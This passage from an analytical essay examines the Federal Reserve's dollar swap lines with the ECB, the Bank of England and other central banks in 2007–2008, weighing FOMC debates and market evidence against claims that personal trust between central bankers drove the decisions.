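Bernanke did not tell the committee why the ECB had been reluctant. One likely reason is that the ECB did not think it needed the Fed's help. Sahasrabuddhe cites the historian Adam Tooze, who reports that European central bankers later said they had not expected difficulty getting dollars. The ECB and the euro area's national central banks also had their own reserves, so they could wait.

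The ECB may also have worried about how a swap line would look to investors. If it had borrowed from the Fed while the Fed did nothing for American banks, they might have concluded that European banks had a problem their own central bank could not solve. If the Fed lent to American banks at the same time, the line would look like part of a joint response to trouble in the dollar market. Commercial banks had a similar reason to prefer an auction to the discount window.

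Carré and Le Maux (2018), in *The Federal Reserve's dollar swap lines and the European Central Bank*, make the related argument that officials spoke of cooperation to avoid the stigma of one-way lending. As evidence they quote Nathan Sheets, a Fed economist, who spoke on 6 December of "some sort of a cooperative arrangement". But Sheets was answering a question about the ECB's reserves and gave a practical reason for cooperating, so his remark is weak evidence that officials were trying to save face.

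The ECB's insistence on a package is stronger evidence, but it also has a more mundane explanation. The Fed's auctions set the rate on the ECB's first dollar loans, so without them the ECB would have needed another way to price those loans. Either motive could have led the ECB to insist on a package.

The Fed also cared about how its actions would look to investors. Kohn thought they might suspect the Fed of panicking about one or two large institutions if it acted alone, but would be more likely to see a problem that affected many markets if several central banks acted together.

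Sahasrabuddhe quotes the journalist David Wessel, who found that key officials at both the Fed and the ECB were reluctant to set up swap lines in the summer of 2007, for different reasons. In a September memo to the FOMC, Johnson and Dudley raised the size of the ECB's reserves as a concern. Poole raised the same point in December.

### The terms and Poole's objection

The lines that the FOMC approved in December were much smaller than those in the September plan, although markets were in worse shape.

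| | Plan of 18 September | Approved or planned in December |
|---|---|---|
| ECB line | $40bn, up to $10bn a week | $20bn, in draws of up to $10bn |
| Swiss National Bank line | $20bn, up to $5bn a week | $4bn, available in one draw |
| Length of the lines | Six months | Up to 180 days |
| The Fed's own auctions | $20bn a week for four weeks | Up to $20bn each for the first auctions, with two before the end of the year |
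| Link between the auctions and the lines | Parallel auctions in the United States and Europe | Auctions in the United States only, with a separate line for each foreign central bank |

The FOMC approved the ECB's line on 6 December by nine votes to one. The Swiss National Bank had not yet made a request, and Bernanke said the committee could deal with a small one the following Tuesday. It did so on 11 December. The Swiss line was a fifth of the size staff had proposed in September, and neither the call nor the minutes explain the reduction.

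Poole cast the only vote against each line. He had asked on the call what a swap would give the ECB that it did not already have in its account at the New York Fed or in its holdings of American government debt. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, he dissented both times because he thought the lines were unnecessary, given the two central banks' large dollar reserves.

Sheets accepted the premise and put the euro area's reserves at roughly $200 billion, ten times the size of the new line. But he thought a cooperative arrangement would give the Fed more advance information about the ECB's plans, and so make it easier for the Fed to control its interest rate.

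Suppose the ECB lent commercial banks $10 billion from its account at the New York Fed. The money would end up in banks' accounts at the Fed, giving banks more cash than the Fed had planned for. The overnight rate would then tend to fall below its target until the Fed drained the extra money. A swap puts the same amount into banks' accounts, but the Fed knows the date and the sum beforehand and can prepare.

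The argument is weaker for the reserves that the ECB held in American government debt. The ECB would have had to sell those securities to investors, who would have paid with dollars already in the banking system, so total bank reserves would not have changed. Sheets argued that the Fed would be better off if the ECB used the Fed's dollars, not that the ECB needed them. Fisher said he was satisfied with the answer, but Poole still voted no.

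Poole's arithmetic was right for a $20 billion line, but his objection no longer held by late October 2008, when the ECB owed the Fed more than all the reserves Sheets had described.

Poole also thought the Fed's auctions were too small to work. He said banks' funding problem ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, while the Fed was offering tens of billions. The swap lines were also too small. They totaled $24 billion, about 2% of the lowest estimate of European banks' dollar funding gap. Bernanke admitted that the amounts might be too small to affect markets, but the Fed could increase them later. He also expected that central banks acting together would send a good signal.

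### The Bank of England joins without a line

The Bank of England took part in the announcement of 12 December without a swap line. On the 6 December call, Bernanke had told the Federal Reserve's committee that the Bank might announce some operations in sterling. He said these were unrelated to the Fed's plans, but that announcing them at the same time would show markets that the major central banks were in contact. Nobody on the call said that the Bank had asked for dollars or that the Fed had refused to provide them.

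Sahasrabuddhe attributes the Bank of England's absence from the swap lines to King's fear of moral hazard. Earlier in 2007 he had opposed emergency lending to banks because it "encourages excessive risk-taking" and makes later crises more likely. Elsewhere in the same chapter she presents these words as King's view of the Fed's early swap lines, but by her own dating he was talking about emergency lending in general, before those lines existed.

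Fed officials had debated the same problem, and Lacker's criticism of the auctions was close to King's. Bernanke replied that a shortage of cash can push prices far from what assets are worth, and that central banks traditionally respond by lending cash against collateral. Kohn pointed out that the auctions would not restore the value of bad mortgage loans, so the banks that had made them would still take the losses. Frederic Mishkin, another Fed governor, added in December that moral hazard is a greater concern when a central bank helps one reckless institution than when it helps a whole market that is short of cash.

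King's objection explains the Bank's position in September better than its position in December. On 13 September the Bank announced emergency support for Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, and depositors withdrew £1 billion the next day. On 18 September Poole noticed that the joint auctions left out the United Kingdom and assumed that this was by choice. But by December the Bank was preparing its own operations to ease the strain in sterling markets.

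Fear of moral hazard also did not have to rule out a swap, since Lacker shared much of King's concern and still found a line for the ECB reasonable. King may have seen no need for dollars at the time, or he may have wanted to avoid lending them to British banks. The available evidence does not show which.

The Bank's part in the joint announcement resulted partly from a conversation between Kohn and Tucker. Sahasrabuddhe recounts that they talked at length while walking to a formal dinner in South Africa. Tucker sensed that the Fed wanted to act jointly. They discussed how central banks could show that they were coordinating while each chose measures to suit its own circumstances. Official discussions followed, and the central banks announced their measures a few weeks later.

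Sahasrabuddhe does not date the walk, but it probably took place in the second half of November 2007, a few weeks before the announcement. That timing fits Kohn's remark on 6 December that he had listened to other central bankers discuss stigma "a couple weeks ago". Tucker did not become the Bank's deputy governor until 2009.

This is the best example from 2007 of a friendship that helped central banks coordinate. The two men could speak frankly, and Tucker learned something about the Fed's intentions that he might not have heard in a formal meeting. Kohn also learned from other central bankers that the Bank of England had the same trouble with stigma as the Fed, and he told the FOMC.

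But the conversation affected the timing and presentation of the measures more than their content. Fed staff had designed the auctions by September, and the Bank of England did not get a swap line until ten months after the walk.

### How much leaders had settled in private

ECB officials told Sahasrabuddhe that Bernanke and Trichet had discussed the swap lines privately before seeking support from their own institutions. She concludes that the two had already reached an informal agreement based on trust, and that the internal debates that followed were "essentially pro forma".

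Some of the evidence supports her. Bernanke had talked with Trichet before bringing a proposal to the FOMC, and staff had already worked out the amounts. Bernanke also prepared decisions in a small group with Kohn, Warsh and Geithner. American law requires the Fed's board to meet in public unless it has grounds to close a meeting, but the rule did not apply to gatherings of fewer than four board members. This group had only three, because Geithner was not on the board.

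On 6 December the vote on the ECB's line looked like a formality. The ECB made its request and the FOMC approved it the same day. Nobody proposed a different amount or a shorter term. Before the vote, Bernanke mentioned that he had promised to get back to Trichet.

Bernanke, however, had promised Trichet information about the proposal, not a swap line. The September meeting is also hard to reconcile with a settled agreement. Bernanke's account of his conversations with Trichet described only a possibility, though Sahasrabuddhe quotes it as evidence that they had arranged the lines in advance. Staff told the Federal Reserve's committee that the two foreign central banks had made only preliminary requests, and Bernanke then put the plan aside. If he and Trichet had already agreed on a line, the ECB would not have needed to come back with a request in December.

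In response to the committee's comments in September, staff also changed the auctions on which the ECB's line depended. They cut the minimum bid from $50 million to $10 million so that smaller banks could take part. They also lowered the share of an auction that one bank could win from 20% to 10%, which addressed Rosengren's worry that a handful of borrowers would take everything. The Fed's board had to approve the auctions separately and did so on 10 December, four days after the FOMC approved the ECB's line.

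Sahasrabuddhe's claim is therefore fair for the December vote on the swap, which few members had ever opposed, but too strong for the package as a whole. Bernanke and Trichet may have reached a firmer understanding by telephone than Bernanke told his colleagues, but any such understanding did not produce a swap line in September.

The two men already knew each other in August, as did Kohn and Tucker, so their relationships cannot explain why the line came in December and not earlier. But by December the markets had worsened and the Fed had auctions ready to launch. Trust may have helped the ECB and the Fed move within a day once both wanted a line, but they also had the September proposal and the 2001 contract to work from.

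## The Bank of England, the Bank of Japan and other rich-country central banks, September and October 2008

The Fed had taken four months to open its first two swap lines. After Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, it opened seven more in nine days, and four weeks after the bankruptcy it stopped limiting how much its largest borrowers could draw. Bernanke, Kohn, Trichet and King had all been in office in 2007, so their friendships alone cannot explain why the Fed acted so much faster in 2008.

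### The delegation of 16 September

The FOMC had a regular meeting that Tuesday. It started late, and Geithner missed it because of growing worries about the insurer AIG. Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008 Released* reproduces the opening of the discussion. Dudley told the committee that the most severe stress was probably in the market where foreign banks got their dollars. Overnight dollar LIBOR stood at 6.44%, more than three times the Fed's 2% target.

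The shortage was also disrupting the Fed's control of interest rates at home. On Monday morning banks in New York were lending to each other at 3% to 3.5%. The New York Fed lent $20 billion, but the rate climbed as high as 6%. The New York Fed lent another $50 billion around noon, and by the end of the day the rate had fallen almost to zero.

One likely reason for such swings is that European banks trade in New York only until about 1 pm, when their own working day ends. Goldberg, Kennedy and Miu (2010), in *Central Bank Dollar Swap Lines and Overseas Dollar Funding Costs*, compared the average rate before 1 pm with the average after it. The two were almost the same from 2002 to July 2007. After that, the morning rate was higher, and the gap was widest in late September and early October 2008. American banks may have caused part of the gap, since they tended to collect spare cash in the morning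 and lend it out later. But to the extent that European demand caused it, the New York Fed was supplying large amounts of dollars to its own market to reach banks in Europe. Swap lines let those banks borrow dollars from their own central banks instead.

Bernanke added swap lines to the agenda that morning. He wanted authority to use them as needed, preferably without a limit, "so I know I've got my own bazooka here". His colleagues laughed. One participant, unnamed in the University of Puget Sound source, wondered whether a large fixed amount or an open limit would work better, and argued that in a crisis you need "more force than the market thinks is necessary".

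The committee voted unanimously to let its Foreign Currency Subcommittee enlarge the existing lines and open new ones until 30 January 2009, according to the Federal Reserve's minutes. The subcommittee consisted of Bernanke, Geithner and Kohn. The stated purpose was to respond promptly to requests from foreign central banks, and the minutes include no dollar limit.

The vote was unanimous partly because the voting members had changed. Poole, who had voted against both of the first lines, had left the St Louis Fed, and neither his successor, James Bullard, nor Lacker had a vote at this meeting. But Fisher, who in 2007 had expected accusations of a European bailout, voted yes.

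The Fed's policymakers handed over control of the swap lines because of a shortage of dollars abroad, before they had recognised how deep the recession would be. They left the Fed's interest rate at 2%, and Bernanke thought policy was "looking actually pretty good", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts detail Fed's struggles amid 2008 financial crisis* (2014).

The delegation made personal ties more useful in one respect, because two of the three members, Bernanke and Kohn, had close contacts at the Bank of England. But central banks whose governors knew neither man well could use the same shortened process.

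### Britain, Japan and Canada

Two days later the Federal Reserve (2008) announced $180 billion of additional swap lines. The ECB and the Swiss National Bank got $70 billion, and three new partners, the central banks of Japan, Britain and Canada, shared the other $110 billion. The central banks could now also lend the dollars overnight. Until then the ECB and the Swiss National Bank had offered them only for 28 or 84 days.

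King had been wary of this kind of lending in 2007. He told Sahasrabuddhe that he had since talked extensively with Kohn, and that the two had already informally discussed a swap between their central banks. His description of an official who trusts his counterpart and calls the Fed therefore fits Britain in September 2008 better than the ECB in 2007. The earlier talks may have saved time, since each side would have known roughly what the other wanted.

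Mervyn King had known Ben Bernanke since the 1980s, but the Bank of England went without a swap line for the first nine months of the programme. The bigger change by September 2008 was in British banks' access to dollars, because the foreign exchange swap market they relied on heavily was close to breaking down.

Some of Sahasrabuddhe's interviewees said that in the earliest days central banks made huge agreements, often overnight, solely on the word of their leaders. Any such period was short in Britain. The Bank of England's *Coordinated central bank action to improve US liquidity* (2008), issued on 18 September, announced that the Bank had already concluded a swap agreement with the Fed.

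Shirakawa recalls that Japan sought a swap line after an extraordinary meeting in the middle of the night, and that the line was running "in a matter of a few days", with no leaks before the launch. He says this reflected "a strong mutual trust among central banks".

Those last words describe trust between institutions at least as much as trust between friends. Shirakawa had become governor only that year, and there is less evidence that he knew the Fed's leaders well than that King did. Yet Japan's first line was 50% larger than Britain's. The needs of the two countries' banks explain the difference better than personal relationships do. The Bank of Japan's borrowing later peaked at $122 billion, compared with $45 billion for the Bank of England.

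The absence of leaks is good evidence of discretion, but everyone involved had a strong reason to keep quiet. News that a central bank was urgently looking for dollars could have frightened its banks' other lenders. The Fed also limited who could see information about its emergency lending. According to the journalist Neil Irwin, whom Sahasrabuddhe quotes, only two people at each of the twelve regional Fed banks had access.

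The Bank of Canada never drew on its line, which was the same size as the one it had received after the attacks of September 2001.

Trichet described the leading central bankers as a "collective brain" that was "equipped with the appropriate synapses". He told Sahasrabuddhe that their relationships of "extraordinary confidence and intimate knowledge" were critical, especially because they had started out with different views of the crisis. Trichet himself thought the Fed could have prevented Lehman's failure and criticised it for letting the bank fail, but the Fed doubled the ECB's swap line three days after the bankruptcy.

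One would expect that sequence if the two sides trusted each other enough to disagree, but also if European banks needed dollars and the Fed wanted them to stop bidding for dollars in New York. The ECB already had a swap line, so the two central banks only had to agree on a larger amount.

Charlie Bean, a deputy governor of the Bank of England during the crisis, told Sahasrabuddhe that things eventually get done without personal relationships, but that such arrangements are hard to set up quickly. If he is right, central banks with weaker ties to the Fed should have waited longer for swap lines.

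### Australia and Scandinavia

On 24 September, six days after announcing swap lines for Britain and Japan, the Fed announced lines for the central banks of Australia, Sweden, Denmark and Norway. All four later drew on them. Sahasrabuddhe's chapter describes no friendships between their governors and the Fed's leaders.

This is some, but not decisive, evidence against Bean's claim. The central bankers Sahasrabuddhe names as interviewees came from other countries, so she may have missed friendships that mattered. Officials from these four central banks had also had chances to meet their American colleagues in Basel. Still, if close friendships had been essential to speed, the gap would probably have been longer than six days, especially since the countries at the centre of the panic had reason to come first.

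Two days later the Fed raised the ECB's swap line to $120 billion and the Swiss National Bank's to $30 billion. It also announced that those two central banks and the Bank of England would make one-week dollar loans to get banks past the end of the quarter, when banks are usually reluctant to lend (Federal Reserve 2008).

### The increase of 29 September

On Monday 29 September the Fed raised the combined total of these lines from $290 billion to $620 billion. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of the Federal Open Market Committee Conference Call*, Dudley told the committee that the nine foreign central banks had decided to seek larger lines "with some encouragement on our part". Only the Bank of Japan had yet to confirm.

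Sahasrabuddhe writes that a swap typically began with a request from one central bank to another and a personal appeal from governor to governor. The increase of 29 September looks more like a programme that Fed staff designed and offered to all nine central banks. The Fed doubled the lines of the ECB and the central banks of Switzerland, Britain and Japan, and tripled those of the other five. It does not appear to have tailored the amounts to particular relationships.

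The subcommittee already had the authority to approve the increase in the swap lines, but Bernanke took it to the full FOMC because the Fed was more than doubling them. The call began at nine in the morning and the Fed planned to announce the increase at ten, so members had little chance to change it. Three of the staff who briefed them had worked all night.

Dudley said the central banks might draw considerably less than the new limits, depending on market conditions. He described the increase as insurance and as a way to reassure markets that the major central banks would respond forcefully. The three-month LIBOR-OIS spread had passed two percentage points the previous Friday, and he thought LIBOR might understate the strain because a rival index based in New York was higher. Almost all lending between banks was now overnight. Over the weekend, European governments had rescued the bank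 Fortis, and Britain had nationalised the mortgage lender Bradford & Bingley.

Charles Evans, president of the Chicago Fed, asked what could go wrong for the Fed's balance sheet now that the swap lines were so large. Bernanke answered that the Fed faced no credit risk, because its counterparties were other central banks. Evans said he supposed those banks were careful about whom they lent to. Nobody asked about a particular country or its governor, and all ten members voted yes.

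This exchange is hard to reconcile with Sahasrabuddhe's argument that, in such fast decisions, trust in institutions depended on trust between their leaders. Bernanke's answer would have applied no matter who was running the ECB. His colleagues may have assumed that he knew his counterparts and would have warned them of any problem, but none of them said so.

The committee's more practical worry was that the extra dollars from the lines tended to push the overnight rate below its target. To counter this, the Treasury had been selling special bills and leaving the proceeds at the Fed, which took the same money back out of the banks. These bills would reach $400 billion that week. Dudley warned that the Fed could not rely on them indefinitely, because the Treasury's room to borrow under the debt limit had been about $900 billion early the previous week and was shrinking rapidly.

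He hoped Congress would let the Fed pay interest on the money banks kept with it. Banks have little reason to lend to each other for less than the Fed pays them, so the Fed could then supply more dollars without losing control of its rate. Congress passed the measure in early October as part of its bank rescue law.

### Lines without a limit

The $620 billion limit lasted two weeks. On 13 October the Federal Reserve (2008) removed the caps for the ECB, the Bank of England and the Swiss National Bank, and a day later it removed the cap for the Bank of Japan.

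The four central banks also changed how they lent dollars. The ECB had previously offered a fixed amount, and banks that wanted more could not get it. Under the new system, called full allotment, each central bank set the interest rate in advance, at about one percentage point above the expected overnight rate (OIS), and lent each bank as much as it requested, provided it had enough collateral. Banks that could borrow dollars more cheaply elsewhere had no reason to apply.

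The central banks scheduled these auctions around the Fed's own. According to Goldberg and colleagues, in a typical 28-day or 84-day auction the Fed took bids from banks in the United States late on Monday morning. At 5 pm the New York Fed sent the OIS rate to the central banks in Frankfurt, Tokyo, London and Zurich. The ECB closed its own bidding at about 3:45 am New York time on Tuesday and published the result soon after. The Fed held back its own results until 10 am, after the others had finished.

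Unlimited lines required more confidence in the borrower than earlier lines had, because a foreign central bank now decided how many dollars the Fed would create. The Fed gave this power to the issuers of four major currencies, but not to the central banks of Canada and Australia, which also had strong reputations and whose lines carried no special restrictions. Banks in those two countries needed far fewer dollars, so a fixed limit was enough.

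### What had changed since December 2007

The dollar shortage was much worse in September 2008 than when the first swap lines opened. By the FOMC meeting on September 16, the three-month LIBOR-OIS spread had widened by three quarters of a percentage point since September 2007, according to the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee September 16, 2008 Presentation Materials*. Most of the rise to more than two points came in the next ten days. The ECB, which in 2007 had been able to wait and insist that the Fed hold its own auctions as well, had much less reason to wait after Lehman failed.

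The Fed also had less to work out, because it had been running swaps with the ECB and the Swiss National Bank for nine months and had the short agreement of 2001 on file. Its lawyers probably started from those agreements when drafting the contracts for Britain and Japan, although the FOMC's minutes do not describe the drafting. The auctions, pricing method and division of credit risk were already in use.

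Central bankers also had little to disagree about. According to a VoxEU column published five years after Lehman's failure, central banks cooperated successfully in 2008 because they could treat the problem as a shortage of cash and didn't have to decide which country's taxpayers would pay for insolvent banks. Cooperation became harder when that question arose in the euro crisis.

These changes would have helped any pair of central banks, whether or not their governors were friends. The interviews do suggest that friendships made the calls easier and let officials speak frankly.

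### How much the central banks borrowed

Two days after the limits were removed, the ECB drew $170.93 billion, the largest single swap of the crisis. By late October the foreign central banks together owed the Fed nearly $500 billion, and the total peaked near $580 billion in December.

The ECB owed about half of that in December, or $291 billion, and the Bank of Japan owed $122 billion the same month. The Bank of England's debt peaked in November.

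Banks were particularly anxious to have enough cash over the end of 2008. Two auctions of 84-day loans, on 6 November and 4 December, added $129 billion and $114 billion to the total. Full-allotment lending accounted for about 85% of the swaps outstanding on 31 December. When the 84-day loans came due in January and February 2009, many banks did not renew them. The total fell by nearly $440 billion in the first half of 2009.

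The price helps explain the decline. At the height of the panic, one percentage point above OIS was far less than most banks would have had to pay in the market. As markets recovered, the central banks' dollars became comparatively expensive. Banks with an American branch could usually borrow more cheaply from the Fed's Term Auction Facility.

Collateral complicated the choice. A central bank lends less than the market value of what a bank pledges, and the difference is called the haircut. Let *h* be the haircut, *r* the central bank's interest rate and *m* the rate the bank pays for unsecured loans in the market. A bank that has $1 of collateral and needs $1 of cash borrows 1 − *h* from the central bank and the rest in the market. It pays in all:

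(1 − *h*) × *r* + *h* × *m*

In an example Goldberg and colleagues give from 11 May 2009, the Fed charged 0.25% on a long loan against European government bonds and took a 36% haircut, while the ECB charged 1.197% and took a 24% haircut. The ECB was cheaper only for a bank that other lenders distrusted enough to charge more than about 6.3% in the market.

By 2009 the swap lines were serving two groups in particular, weak banks and banks that could not use the Fed's auctions. Heavy borrowing in October 2008 is good evidence of a general dollar shortage, but the borrowing that remained the following spring reflects the condition of particular banks more than a general shortage.

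### Whether the lines eased the shortage

Researchers often measure the shortage by what a bank paid to get dollars through a foreign exchange swap, compared with borrowing them outright. The difference is called the basis. Let *S* be today's price of a euro in dollars, *F* the price agreed today for a euro delivered when the loan ends, and *r*(€) and *r*($) the interest rates on euros and dollars over that period. Then:

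basis = (*F* / *S*) × (1 + *r*(€)) − (1 + *r*($))

In an invented example, a euro costs $1.25 today, and three months' interest is 1.25% on euros and 1% on dollars. A bank borrows €80 and swaps it for $100. After three months it owes €81, which costs it $102 if the swap fixed the later price at $1.2593 per euro. A bank that could borrow $100 directly would repay $101. The extra dollar is 1% over three months, or roughly 4% a year.

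The real basis rose above 4% a year in October 2008. Traders normally keep it near zero, because anyone who can borrow dollars at the lower rate can profit by lending them through swaps. During the crisis they could not borrow enough dollars to do this. An unlimited swap line should restrain the basis even without this trade, because a European bank with good collateral has no reason to pay four percentage points extra in the market when the ECB will lend it dollars at one point above OIS.

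The basis fell after its October peak, but it is harder to tell how much of the fall was due to the swap lines. The first studies covered a period when the lines were small. John Taylor and John Williams examined August 2007 to March 2008 and found that the Fed's seven domestic auctions in that period had no effect on the three-month LIBOR-OIS spread. James McAndrews, Asani Sarkar and Zhenyu Wang objected that this test used the level of the spread, which many other things were keeping high, and ignored the days on which the Fed announced its measures.

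They tested daily changes in the spread instead and included the announcements. In this test, both the announcements and the auctions reduced the spread, and most of the announcement effect came from news about the swap lines. Tao Wu also found that the Fed's auctions lowered the spread, but his method assumed a permanent shift from 12 December 2007, so his estimate of their effect could have included any other lasting improvement that began around then.

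All three studies cover only the period before Lehman failed, when the lines never exceeded $67 billion. Naohiko Baba and Frank Packer covered the more important period that followed, using daily prices for swaps between the dollar and three other currencies up to January 2009. They found that the central banks' dollar auctions mainly made the basis less volatile before Lehman failed, and also lowered it afterwards. The effects of individual auctions were mixed and depended on the length of the loans.

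Baba and Packer warned that the unlimited lines came shortly after many other measures. On 8 October the Fed, the ECB, the Bank of England and others cut interest rates together, and the British government announced what amounted to partly nationalising its weakest banks. A study of daily prices cannot easily separate the effects of measures only a few days apart.

Goldberg and colleagues reviewed these papers and concluded that the lines were useful, but that the effect of any particular line or announcement was hard to measure. Their review mostly covers the direction and statistical significance of the effects, and seldom their size. All three worked at the New York Fed, which ran the lines, but they did report other reasons why dollar markets had improved. Dealers and bank treasurers told them that foreign banks had written down their American assets and so had less to fund, and that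 the American banks that usually supplied dollars had steadied.

A 2025 study by Kloks has a cleaner design because central banks hold swap-line auctions on days fixed in advance for operational reasons, so the timing does not depend on that day's market stress. Kloks found that net demand for dollars from customers of American banks was lower when a swap line was available. A $10 billion fall in that demand cut trading costs, measured by the effective spread between buying and selling prices, by 1.1 basis points, or about a hundredth of a percentage point. This supports the idea that swap lines work by drawing demand out of the private market. But the estimate covers only trading costs, and one cannot simply scale it up to estimate how $580 billion affected the price of dollar funding in 2008.

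Prices also differed widely between banks, which the average does not show. Goldberg and colleagues compared the interest rates that 43 banks, nearly all European, quoted each day for euro loans, grouping the banks by Moody's ratings of their financial strength. The gap between strong and weak banks was widest in late November 2008, more than a month after the lines became unlimited, and stayed wide well into the third quarter of 2009. Weak banks could borrow through the lines, but other lenders still did not trust them.

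The evidence is weakest for the last lines the Fed opened. Joshua Aizenman and Gurnain Pasricha studied the Fed's announcement of lines for Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore. The cost of insuring those countries' debt against default fell at the announcement, but it also fell for other emerging economies, and for most of them the decline had begun earlier. On average, the four currencies rose against the dollar while those of countries without a line fell, but the four then lost their gains.

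## Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore, October 2008

The Fed opened seven swap lines in September 2008 with little internal debate. Debate resumed on 28 October, when its staff proposed lines for the central banks of Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore. The Fed had lent to rich countries' central banks for decades, but emerging economies in trouble usually went to the IMF. *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines* (Sheets, Truman and Lowery, 2018) compares the step to crossing the Rubicon. Nathan Sheets ran the Fed's international finance division in 2008 and presented the proposal to the FOMC, so the paper partly defends his own work.

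These lines are a better test of the influence of personal ties than the earlier ones. The ECB's banks needed so many dollars that the Fed would probably have helped whoever ran the ECB. In October the Fed had to pick a few emerging economies while others were also asking, and whether a country got a line could have depended on its governor's friends in Washington.

### The staff's proposal

Sheets gave three reasons for choosing these countries, according to the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on October 28-29, 2008* (2008).

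1. They were large and systemically important. Mexico, Brazil and South Korea each had a GDP of around $1 trillion, and Singapore was a major financial centre. Trouble in any of them could spread to the United States, whose links with Mexico were especially close.
2. Their governments had run them well, and their troubles came mostly from contagion. They had low inflation and roughly balanced budgets, or a large surplus in Singapore's case.
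3. A swap line was likely to help. Dollar shortages had worsened significantly in Brazil and South Korea. They were milder in Mexico and Singapore, which wanted protection in case conditions deteriorated, particularly around the end of the year.

These criteria left a lot of room for judgement. Singapore's economy was far smaller than the other three countries', and Sheets admitted that any cut-off would be partly arbitrary. He thought India had the next best case. The staff already had requests from these four central banks when they presented the criteria, and may have chosen the criteria to fit them.

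Each line would be worth $30 billion, like those of Canada, Sweden and Australia, and would expire on 30 April 2009. But the staff added safeguards that the rich countries' lines lacked. The Foreign Currency Subcommittee would have to approve every drawing, and no single drawing could exceed $5 billion. The borrower would have to announce that it had drawn on the line and explain how it had distributed the dollars.

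The Fed would also have a right of set-off, allowing it to seize other assets a defaulting central bank held at the New York Fed. Suppose Brazil drew $5 billion at a hypothetical exchange rate of 2 reais to the dollar. The Fed would hold 10 billion reais. If Brazil refused to repay after the real had lost half its value, those reais would be worth $2.5 billion. The Fed could take the missing $2.5 billion from Brazil's other assets at the New York Fed.

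Rosengren noticed a gap in this protection, since a country about to default could withdraw its assets first. Sheets agreed, but said the country would have to move fast because no loan would last longer than three months. He had already told Evans that the Fed could lose money only in the unlikely event that the borrowing banks defaulted, their central bank refused to pay and its currency collapsed.

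### The Treasury, the State Department and the IMF

Bernanke had discussed the plan with the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, and the secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice. He told the committee that both thought these were the right four countries if the Fed was going to do this at all, and that it probably shouldn't add more. Officials in both departments warned the Fed's staff that a longer list could bring many more requests or political pressure.

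In the Yale Program on Financial Stability's *Lessons Learned Oral History Project Interview* (2019), Sheets said Bernanke had wanted the two secretaries' broad support, although the decision remained the Fed's. The secretaries' agreement is some evidence against favouritism among central bankers, because neither secretary was a central banker. The evidence is limited, though, because they were probably reacting to names the Fed had given them.

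On the morning of the meeting Bernanke also spoke to Dominique Strauss-Kahn, the head of the IMF. The IMF was about to create a fast loan facility with few conditions, which its board expected to approve the next day. They agreed that the facility and the swap lines would complement each other, and decided to announce them together. Sheets and colleagues think the IMF would have taken longer without the Fed's plans.

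### The objections

The four countries already held large dollar reserves, with much of the money in accounts at the New York Fed. Stern asked "what are reserves for if they don't use them" in a crisis like this one. Geithner answered that a central bank may suddenly need a lot of dollars and should be able to get them without selling securities into a panic. He said the United States had no obligation to help but had an interest in doing so. Kohn said that some of the reserves were bonds of the agencies that finance American mortgages, and that heavy selling could hurt the mortgage market.

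A year later, in a discussion that Sheets and colleagues quote, Yellen added that a country selling its reserves in a crisis can spread its troubles to other markets. She said a swap line avoids this by adding new dollars.

Lacker asked why the Fed should accept pesos or won if these countries really wanted to turn Treasury securities into cash, when it could lend against the securities themselves through a repurchase agreement, or repo. A repo would have closed the gap that Rosengren found, because the Fed would have held the securities until the loan ended. Geithner replied that the right of set-off had effectively the same result, but this was not quite true if the borrower could empty its account first.

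Kohn worried that demanding securities would suggest that the Fed doubted these central banks. Bernanke objected that changing the contract would mean renegotiating everything, and he wanted to make the announcement with the IMF the next day. Sheets later conceded that the choice was difficult, since repos were safer for the Fed but gave the borrowers less flexibility.

Rosengren saw repos as a way to avoid choosing between countries. The Fed could lend to any other country that kept enough Treasury securities in New York, and the rest could go to the IMF. He feared that countries without a swap line would otherwise suffer the stigma of IMF borrowing. Sheets did not consider this a major risk. Investors already regarded these four as the largest and best-run emerging economies, he said, so the Fed was "ratifying perceptions rather than creating new ones".

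Thomas Hoenig, the president of the Kansas City Fed, asked what would happen if Chile requested a swap line next. He expected one more request to soon become three. Sheets thought that supporting Brazil, Mexico and South Korea would make trouble elsewhere less likely, but he left the decision on Chile to the committee.

Lacker also said that doubt about which countries qualified for swap lines could itself unsettle markets, as many economists thought IMF rescues had done in the 1990s. Sheets answered that the press release would set out the criteria and that his staff could be blunt with applicants. Geithner added that the new IMF facility would let other countries borrow with relatively little stigma.

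Charles Plosser, president of the Philadelphia Fed, raised the most objections. He pointed out that Mexico already had a $3 billion line under an agreement linked to the North American free trade deal, and asked why it couldn't use that. Sheets said that the Fed could probably enlarge the old line to $30 billion, but that the new one had better safeguards and suited the current crisis. Plosser also noted that foreign groups owned most of Mexico's large banks, which could get dollars from the ECB. Dudley replied that their collateral was often in the wrong country.

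Plosser disliked asking the State Department which countries the Fed should lend to. He would have preferred to send everyone to the IMF first and keep the Fed as a backstop. Bernanke objected that the IMF had too little money, and Plosser replied that nobody yet knew how much these countries would need. Sheets then said that the IMF could lend at most about $250 billion worldwide and that the four swap lines together came to $120 billion.

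That answered Plosser well, but Rosengren and Hoenig less well. Sheets had heard that several countries were interested in the IMF facility, yet none ever borrowed from it. Sheets and colleagues blame its conditions, although these were light, and the stigma of IMF lending. Duran, in *The International Lender of Last Resort for Emerging Countries*, traces this stigma to emerging economies' past experience with international institutions, and thinks their central banks also preferred swaps because they were becoming more independent. The Fed refused everyone else who asked for a line, so the many new lines that Plosser feared never came.

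### The vote

Bernanke asked the ten voting members for their views one by one. Of the four main objectors, only Plosser had a vote. He approved "with reluctance" and called the lines a very slippery slope. Stern was also reluctant and doubted that the lines would contribute much. Nobody voted against them, and the Federal Reserve's minutes list the decision as unanimous.

Bernanke, Kohn and Geithner could approve drawings by the four central banks, but only the full committee could add a fifth. In September it had let the Foreign Currency Subcommittee open new lines without asking the full committee. Geithner would have liked the same freedom for further emerging economies, but most members who addressed the question wanted those requests to come back to them.

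At the same meeting the committee approved New Zealand's line without discussion or the extra safeguards. Members evidently found it easier to trust a small rich country than a large emerging one, whatever they thought of its governor. Kohn later said that the emerging-market lines had put the FOMC in the "uncomfortable" position of judging other countries' policies and the needs of their banks.

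### Guillermo Ortiz and the Mexican line

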